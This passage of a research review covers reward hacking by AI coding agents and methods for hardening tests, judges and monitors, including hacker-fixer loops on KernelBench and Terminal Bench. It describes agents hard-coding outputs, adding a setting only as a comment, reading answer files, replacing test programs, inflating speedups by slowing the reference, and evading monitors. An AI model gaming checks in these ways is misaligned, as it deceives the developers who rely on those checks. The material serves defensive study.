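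The comparison probably misses some of the methods' errors, because the reviewers only spot-checked the runs that no method had flagged. A hack that every method missed would usually count as honest work. Twelve reward hacks are also too few to rank the better judges. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers have had less success with LLM judges, and that contest programs are probably easier to judge than large codebases.

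The ambiguous problems also show how false rejects can encourage bypasses. Codex hard-coded answers on four of those nine problems, but on only one of the other 145. If the tests reject valid answers, an agent may be able to pass only by copying the expected output. Nine problems give only a rough estimate of the size of this effect.

Held-out tests can also combine features that the visible tests check separately. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The gap between the pass rates on visible and held-out tests grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but an honest agent can also write features that work separately and fail together. For the deletion obligation, such a test might have a customer place a new order just after asking the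 company to delete their data.

### Why one reward is not enough

Alibaba's Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no single reward can keep guiding the training of coding agents as they improve. The team compares rewards by how easy they are to apply at scale, how much of the user's intention they capture, and how well they resist exploitation. In the team's view, most existing methods have only two of these strengths. Tests are easy to scale and fairly hard to exploit, but cover little of what the user wants. LLM judges are also easy to scale and cover more, but a stronger model can learn to fool them. Expert reviewers capture the user's intention well and are hard to fool, but can't review enough code.

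The paper's experiments show how a rising test score can hide a problem. The researchers trained a Qwen model to fix bugs in real software projects and rewarded it for passing the tests. The model learned shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. The researchers then added a monitor that checked the model's commands, file edits and network use, and penalised suspicious behaviour. They updated the monitor's list of patterns as new shortcuts appeared.

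| Average over three benchmarks | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. The evidence for the improvement has a weakness, though. The same monitor supplied the penalty and measured the result, so a model that had learned to hide its shortcuts from it would also appear to have improved.

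A monitor could help with "One record only" if it showed that the agent had copied Ada's address from the test file. It would probably not help with "Hiding flag", because an agent could write that code in good faith, without doing anything suspicious.

The team also had an AI agent evaluate complete software projects. At first, the agent often read the code without running it and passed plausible programs that didn't work. After the researchers told it to run its own tests, it picked the best of up to four versions of a project 57.9% of the time, as measured by the project's original tests. Further instructions to test the whole program, leave the code unchanged and avoid reading unnecessary files raised this to 67.4%, but even more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6%. As in the studies by Jin and Chen, longer instructions did not reliably produce better judgements.

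User feedback is another possible reward, and the team considers it the closest to what users want. Training on it improved results on all five of the team's benchmarks. But it would be little help in judging whether code implements the deletion obligation, since a customer who asks a company to delete their data can't look inside its database.

The experiments support combining several kinds of check, but they don't prove the stronger claim in *The Verification Horizon* that reward hacking is inevitable whenever a model trains for long enough on an imperfect reward. In Zhang's experiment with weak tests for short programs, for example, training didn't increase the rate of false accepts. Rice's theorem, which the paper cites, doesn't prove the claim either. The paper's better argument is that people often can't state everything they want until they see a program that gets it wrong.

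### Code and privacy law

Legal obligations are harder to test than contest problems because the law rarely specifies which code would violate it. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tests whether automated tools can name the articles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, that a piece of code violates. Its 1,951 labelled violations come from 15 open-source Android projects. The paper compares eight language models and two systems built on language models with a checker that parses the code and applies more than 35 rules.

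When given a single line of code, the rule-based checker named a correct article first in 1.9% of cases, compared with 61.6% for Qwen2.5-72B, the best model. The checker's rules match combinations such as collecting data without asking for consent, and a single line rarely contains enough information to apply them. With whole files, the checker reached 9.8%, ahead of seven of the eight models. An agent that could search the code and look up articles did best, at 17.4%.

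These figures are weak evidence about how well the tools would check compliance. All the examples are violations, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool would reject lawful code. More than half come from a single spyware project. The 887 pieces of code carry 442 labels for Article 6, which requires a lawful basis for using personal data, so a tool that always answered "Article 6" could be right for up to half of them. Some labels are also doubtful. One line that opens a camera is labelled a violation of the article on security because the code doesn't document what it does with the data.

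The researchers also chose which code changes to examine by searching for words such as "camera", "location" and "write". The benchmark may therefore leave out violations that use none of these words, which are the ones a keyword search would miss.

Ran and colleagues describe a case that better rules or models can't settle from the code alone. An app reads the phone's identification number with a single function call. The call may be lawful if the app uses the number for security, and unlawful if the app uses it to track the user without consent. Judging the call requires knowing its purpose, what the user agreed to and what happens to the number afterwards.

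### What people have to decide

The deletion example has so far assumed that the obligation covers every row in the company's tables and nothing else. Someone with responsibility for the obligation has to decide whether that is right. Their answers can change which submissions are correct:

- If hiding a record from everyone counts as deletion, "Hiding flag" is acceptable.
- If backups count, "Unexpected names" fails unless the company also deletes the person's data from its backups within 30 days.
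- If the company has sent the data to a delivery firm and those copies count, deleting its own rows isn't enough.
- If the company must keep invoices for tax purposes, "Unexpected names" may delete too much, because it removes the person's rows from every table.
- If the 30 days start only once the company has confirmed who made the request, a test that starts counting when the request arrives may reject a program that is on time.

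Examples make these decisions easier. A developer can show "Hiding flag" to the company's lawyer, ask whether it is acceptable, and turn the answer into a test that reads the tables directly. The requirements that LLM judges wrongly add can also be useful. If a judge rejects `forget` because it leaves the backups alone, the developer should ask the lawyer whether the obligation covers backups rather than treat the rejection as proof of a defect.

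## Hunting for bypasses in rounds

A developer can have a model look for bypasses before an agent submits code like "Hiding flag". The developer then repairs the check and has the model try again. The aim is to harden the check, which means changing it so that known bypasses fail while correct work still passes. In 2026, researchers automated this cycle and measured its effect on both attacks and honest work.

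### How many tasks agents can pass without solving them

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works at the command line. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass each task's check without doing the task. The models couldn't see the check's source code. Because a model told to cheat sometimes solves the task instead, an LLM judge read every run that passed.

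The judge classed 3,632 of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks. These runs covered 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. The researchers reviewed the first 49 of those tasks by hand and found no mistakes by the judge. The models were told to cheat, so the 16% is the share of tasks they could cheat on and doesn't measure how often they would cheat unprompted.

At least one of the hacked checks was a token match. The task was to add a setting to a configuration file so that a service would wait for its disk. An agent added the setting as a comment, which satisfied the check's text search but had no effect on the service, like the comment in `save_c`. In other tasks, agents read the answers from unprotected files or replaced system programs with imitations. Many tasks had several unrelated bypasses, so blocking one left the others open.

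*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, reports a higher figure of 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 (22%). For Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the count rises from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. Yet both papers report the same 4,848 passing runs and 3,632 hacks, so the difference probably comes from how the runs were grouped into tasks. The true share of hackable tasks is therefore less certain than either percentage suggests.

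Cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, a factor of about 24, depending only on how METR scored cheating.

### The hacker-fixer loop

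The loop that Zhong and colleagues built has three roles, each normally played by a language model. Before it starts, the solver tries the original task up to four times. If it never passes, the researchers leave the task out. Each round then has three steps:

1. **Attack.** The hacker tries to pass the check without doing the task. It gets three attempts and sees summaries of the ones that failed. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the check robust.
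2. **Repair.** The fixer reads the successful attack and the check's source code, then edits a copy of the check. If it decides that the hacker really solved the task, it can report that instead.
3. **Validation.** The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited check. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop undoes the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop runs for at most ten rounds of attack and repair.

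Without the hacker, the fixer would have to guess where the check is weak. The hacker also has to return after every repair, because a new version of the check may have a different weakness. The solver protects honest work. Without it, the hacker and fixer could settle on a check that rejects everything, because such a check stops every attack. This is a practical risk. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the correct reference solution.

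Zhong and colleagues added two features to help the loop find more bypasses. One lets the hacker read the check's source code for the first eight rounds, although the attackers they want to stop can't. On one KernelBench problem, this helped the hacker find that, because speedup is a ratio, it could raise the result by slowing down the reference program instead of speeding up its own. One such attack produced a reported speedup of 93,862. The loop's hackers succeeded with this idea twice, while a model without the source never did in 49 attempts. Repairing the weakness also stops an attacker who finds it by luck.

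The fixers can also share repairs. If many tasks use the same testing code, a repair for one usually works for the rest. Sharing saves each fixer from solving the same problem again, but it doesn't help with a weakness that only one task has.

### KernelBench

The researchers ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 single-operation problems, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. To save computing time, they replaced the solver with each problem's reference solution, so they kept an edit if the reference solution still passed.

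They then tested the check for one problem, multiplying square matrices, since all 100 problems had started with the same check. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro made 133 attacks based on 15 publicly reported strategies and 49 attacks without hints. It also wrote 49 honest solutions. An attack succeeded if its reported speedup was at least 12, and an honest solution passed if its speedup was at least 0.5.

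| Version of the check | Known attacks that passed | Attacks without hints that passed | Honest solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Final, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The final check stopped every attack in the test, but it also rejected every honest solution. PyTorch has a standard function for compiling and loading a custom CUDA kernel, and the task's instructions show how to use it. The reference solution never calls this function, so it still passed when the fixers blocked the function along with the attacks, and the loop kept the edit.

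The loop briefly corrected the mistake in round 11. While importing shared repairs, the fixer tested them on a small honest kernel, and the kernel failed. The fixer narrowed the repair, and 94% of Gemini's honest solutions then passed. But the next rounds imported the broad version again from other tasks, which undid the correction.

After the run, the researchers showed the fixer the check and an honest program that failed it, and asked for the smallest edit that would let the program pass. The fixer relaxed one defence that had blocked the standard function and another that had run each timed trial in a new thread, which broke programs that managed their own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library. The check then accepted 98% of the honest solutions by Gemini and 92% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, and still stopped every attack. Zhong and colleagues are describing this relaxed version when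 they say that the loop preserved the acceptance of honest solutions on KernelBench.

Relaxing a defence can let more attacks succeed. In round 5, the same two changes raised the success rate of known attacks from 5% to 41%, and of attacks without hints from 0% to 61%. The two defences were presumably stopping most of the attacks then, and by round 8 other repairs stopped them too. A developer who relaxes a check should therefore rerun all the earlier attacks as well as the honest solutions.

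The final 0% success rate also has limits. If the 133 known attacks were independent, the true rate could be as high as 2.2% with 95% confidence, and the upper limit is probably higher because many of the attacks share a strategy. An attack that faked a fivefold speedup would also count as unsuccessful, because the threshold was twelvefold. The researchers generated the attacks once and ran the same programs against each version of the check, so the attackers couldn't adapt. The hacker inside the loop could adapt, and it was still finding new bypasses when the run ended.

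### What source access and shared repairs added

The researchers repeated the KernelBench run without source access, without shared repairs, and without either. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks on the final checks.

| Hacker can read the source | Fixers share repairs | Known attacks that passed | Attacks without hints that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 52% | 20% |
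| No | Yes | 6% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 2% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% |

Either feature alone stopped most of the attacks. With neither, the hacker had no new attacks to try after two rounds, and the loop labelled the check robust even though half of the known attacks still worked. Against attacks by Claude Opus 4.7, that check was no better than the original.

On Terminal Bench, shared repairs without source access raised the success rate of known attacks from 42.9% to 50.7%, not counting runs that a judge considered honest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the hacker never tried attacks of this kind, and that the repairs added scripts these attacks could take over.

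### Terminal Bench

Terminal Bench is a harder test of the loop because its tasks vary much more. The researchers used 77 tasks, and this time Gemini 3 Flash also acted as the solver.

| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Passed the original check | Passed the hardened check |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 50.4% | 39.4% |
| Attacks without hints | 39.2% | 16.7% |
| Honest attempts | 76.1% | 65.2% |

The loop stopped more than half of the attacks that Gemini devised, but only about a fifth of the known ones. People had discovered all eight known strategies, most of which interfere with the software that runs the tests. The most effective one leaves a process running to tamper with the tests later, and it still worked in 72.9% of attempts.

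Some repairs made honest attempts fail because they allowed only one way of solving a task. In one task, the agent has to debug a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compares the program's gradients (the slopes it uses to improve the fit) with those of a reference. The test catches an agent that only pretends the fit has succeeded, but it also rejects a valid solution that changes the formula the program minimises.

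The drop of 10.9 percentage points doesn't exactly measure the rise in the false reject rate, because some of the honest attempts were probably defective and the original check may have accepted a few of them by mistake. Rejecting those would be an improvement.

### When a stricter check is worth its cost

The value of hardening the Terminal Bench check depends on how many submissions are attacks. Suppose 20 of every 100 are attacks like the ones Gemini made without hints. Hardening stops another 4.5 of those attacks (22.5%) but also rejects another 8.7 of the 80 honest attempts (10.9%), so the developer loses about two honest solutions for each additional attack stopped.

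| Attacks per 100 submissions | Additional attacks stopped | Honest solutions lost | Lost per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| 33 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 11.3 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

If q is the share of attacks, the two numbers are equal when

22.5q = 10.9(1−q),

which gives q = 10.9/33.4, or about 33%. The researchers also report results in which an attack counts only if an LLM judge confirms that it was a real exploit. With those figures, the break-even point is about 36%. For the known attacks, which hardening reduced by only 11 percentage points, it is about 50%.

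This calculation assumes that

- accepting an attack costs as much as losing an honest solution
- every honest attempt that the original check accepted was correct
- the submissions resemble those in the test
- nobody changes their behaviour in response to the new check.

The most important assumption is how bad one error is relative to the other. If accepting an attack is w times as bad as losing an honest solution, the break-even share is 10.9/(10.9 + 22.5w), which is about 20% for w = 2 and about 5% for w = 10. In training, a bypass that the model can repeat may be far worse than a lost solution, but rejecting honest entries may be worse in a competition with few cheats.

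Counting errors this way can also favour a useless check. The unrelaxed KernelBench check accepted nothing in the test, yet it would count as an improvement over the original once 56% of submissions were attacks.

### Isolating the check and testing repairs more thoroughly

In their October 2026 paper, Zeng and colleagues changed the loop in ways that address both the environment attacks on Terminal Bench and the mistaken repairs on KernelBench. They studied weak-to-strong hardening, in which a weaker model prepares a check to withstand attacks by stronger ones. GPT-5.6-Luna hardened the Terminal Bench checks, and GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked them.

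Before the first round, the system moves the check to a clean container and copies over only the files on a list of those the agent was supposed to produce. This leaves behind any system program that the agent has altered, as with the Lean proofs compiled in a separate container. The fixer can later shorten or extend the list.

A repair then has to pass three tests:

- A reviewer model confirms that the repair doesn't weaken the check or change the task.
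- Every stored honest solution that can still run passes.
- A solver that has seen neither the check nor the reference solution completes the task.

The fresh solver can catch mistakes that stored solutions miss. In an image classification task, the fixer shortened the list of files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. The fresh solver's honest solution failed because it needed a file that was no longer on the list. The system rejected the repair, and the fixer put the file back while keeping its new defences.

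The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Only the last column covers attackers that could read the check's source.

| Version | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with hints | Attacks with the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated check, no repairs | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Isolated check, up to 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
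| Same rounds without isolation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Isolated check and rounds, without the three tests | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Isolation alone stopped most of the known attacks without rejecting honest work more often. The rounds of repair mattered more against attackers that could read the source, though those attackers still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts.

Compared with the original, the full method lowered the success rate of attacks without hints by 57.8 percentage points. It also lowered honest acceptance by 1.9 points, which could be chance. If rejecting an honest attempt is as bad as accepting an attack, the full method is better once more than about 3% of submissions are attacks. Dropping the three tests would stop a few more attacks but reject another 20% of honest attempts, which would be worthwhile only if more than 80% of submissions were attacks. The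 tests partly duplicate each other, since honest acceptance was still 91.5% when only the fresh solver was removed.

This does not show that the new loop is ten times as good as the old one, because the models are newer and the researchers chose tasks that Luna could both solve and hack. On 155 tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, honest acceptance for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92.5% to 84.5%, while its success without hints fell from 71.2% to 27.5%. The break-even point there is about 15%.

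Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the rounds were necessary. They collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated check and had the fixer address them all in a single repair. With the three tests in place, Opus 5 succeeded in 83.3% of attacks when it could read the source, compared with 63.1% after repeated rounds. Part of the difference may come from effort, because the rounds cost about $1.45 per task in model fees and the single repair cost $0.24.

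### Attacking a benchmark while building it

Developers can also attack their own checks before anyone else uses them. Zeng, Liu and Lin did this in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) for a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, in which agents extend their own code over 5 to 15 steps. The table lists some of the attacks that beat early versions of the checks.

| Class of attack | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
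| Changing the recorded score | The step passed | The score travels through a channel the agent can't write to |
| Replacing the program that runs the tests | The step passed | The check loads its own copy first |
| Reading the expected outputs | 62 of 133 test cases passed | Submitted code runs without permission to read them |
| Hiding a copy of an official program in the submission | The step passed | The check scans every file, including compressed ones |
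| Switching off warnings about outdated code | The warning test passed | The check records warnings inside the running program |
| Reusing stored results | A 194-fold speedup, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution | The inputs change on every timed call |

Most of these repairs restrict what the submitted code can reach or observe, so rewording the code doesn't get around them. The benchmark's developers also added tests that a program can't pass by always giving the same result. For example, the tests for an interpreter for the Lua programming language include programs that must stop with an error, so an interpreter that ignores errors and runs everything to the end fails.

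The developers tested each repair against the attack and the reference solutions, but they give no false reject rate. This is a gap because a check can accept the reference solution and reject every other honest one, as happened in KernelBench. Expert reviewers examined every task twice, which should have caught some such mistakes. On 31 of the tasks, at least one of the nine models tested passed every step, which is direct evidence that those checks can accept correct work. No model did so on the other 38. Those tasks may be too hard, but the scores alone can't rule out that some of the checks reject correct work.

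### Hardening and detection in other studies

Gupta and Joshi collect further results on hardening. In one study, an attacker with a single attempt found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The rate rose to 28.5% when the attacker could keep trying. An automated loop in the same study repaired 9 of 11 hackable programming tasks for $3.60. In another study, hardening the graders of tasks that require agents to use tools cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

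A developer can also harden an LLM judge by training it on outputs that fooled it. In one experiment that the survey describes, this training lowered the average number of false accepts during reinforcement learning from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred without it. But the hardened judges still had similar weaknesses, and when the researchers searched for new trigger phrases, these fooled the judges in 8.75% to 31% of cases.

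Repairing only the worst checks can take less work than repairing them all. In Zhang's experiment with weak tests for short programs, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false accepts that training would have rewarded.

Attacks are harder to detect when the cheating lies in what the code does rather than in how it looks. Gupta and Joshi describe a detector that compares ten runs at a time instead of judging each alone. Comparing runs raised its macro-F1, an average of its F1 scores across classes, from 0.45 to 0.63 on artificial examples of cheating by coding agents. But for hacks that depend on the meaning of the code, the scores stayed between 0 and 0.4.

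In another method, researchers found a pattern of internal model activity associated with shortcuts and, during training, gave less credit to attempts that showed it strongly. The share of attempts that cheated fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it on only one exploit.

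Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false accepts during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Neither version of the hacker-fixer loop has been tested this way yet. The results on KernelBench and Terminal Bench show how the hardened checks perform against a fixed set of attackers, not what a model would learn if it were trained against those checks.

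### Bypasses that stay open

The loop repairs only the bypasses its hacker finds. In a KernelBench problem about averaging numbers, the hacker used by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues tampered with the reference, read saved answers, computed correctly only while being checked, and reused a stored result. After five repairs, the next three attacks failed, and the loop labelled the check robust. Claude Opus 5 then found another bypass, which moved the work to a processor that the timer didn't measure.

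For this reason, a "robust" label should always come with the attacker's name and the number of attempts. It will also go out of date when a stronger model appears. Zhong and colleagues recommend updating the hacker regularly, and expect the loop to work best when the hacker and the model being checked are from the same generation, because they are likely to produce similar attacks.

Changing the check can't fix every bypass. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to destroy a file with `shred`, a program that overwrites the data several times before deleting it. An agent can instead use `rm`, which removes the file without overwriting it. Both leave the container in the same visible state, and the check can't examine the underlying disk, so no test of the result can distinguish them. A check could search the agent's commands for the word "shred", but that would only show that the agent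 had typed the word.
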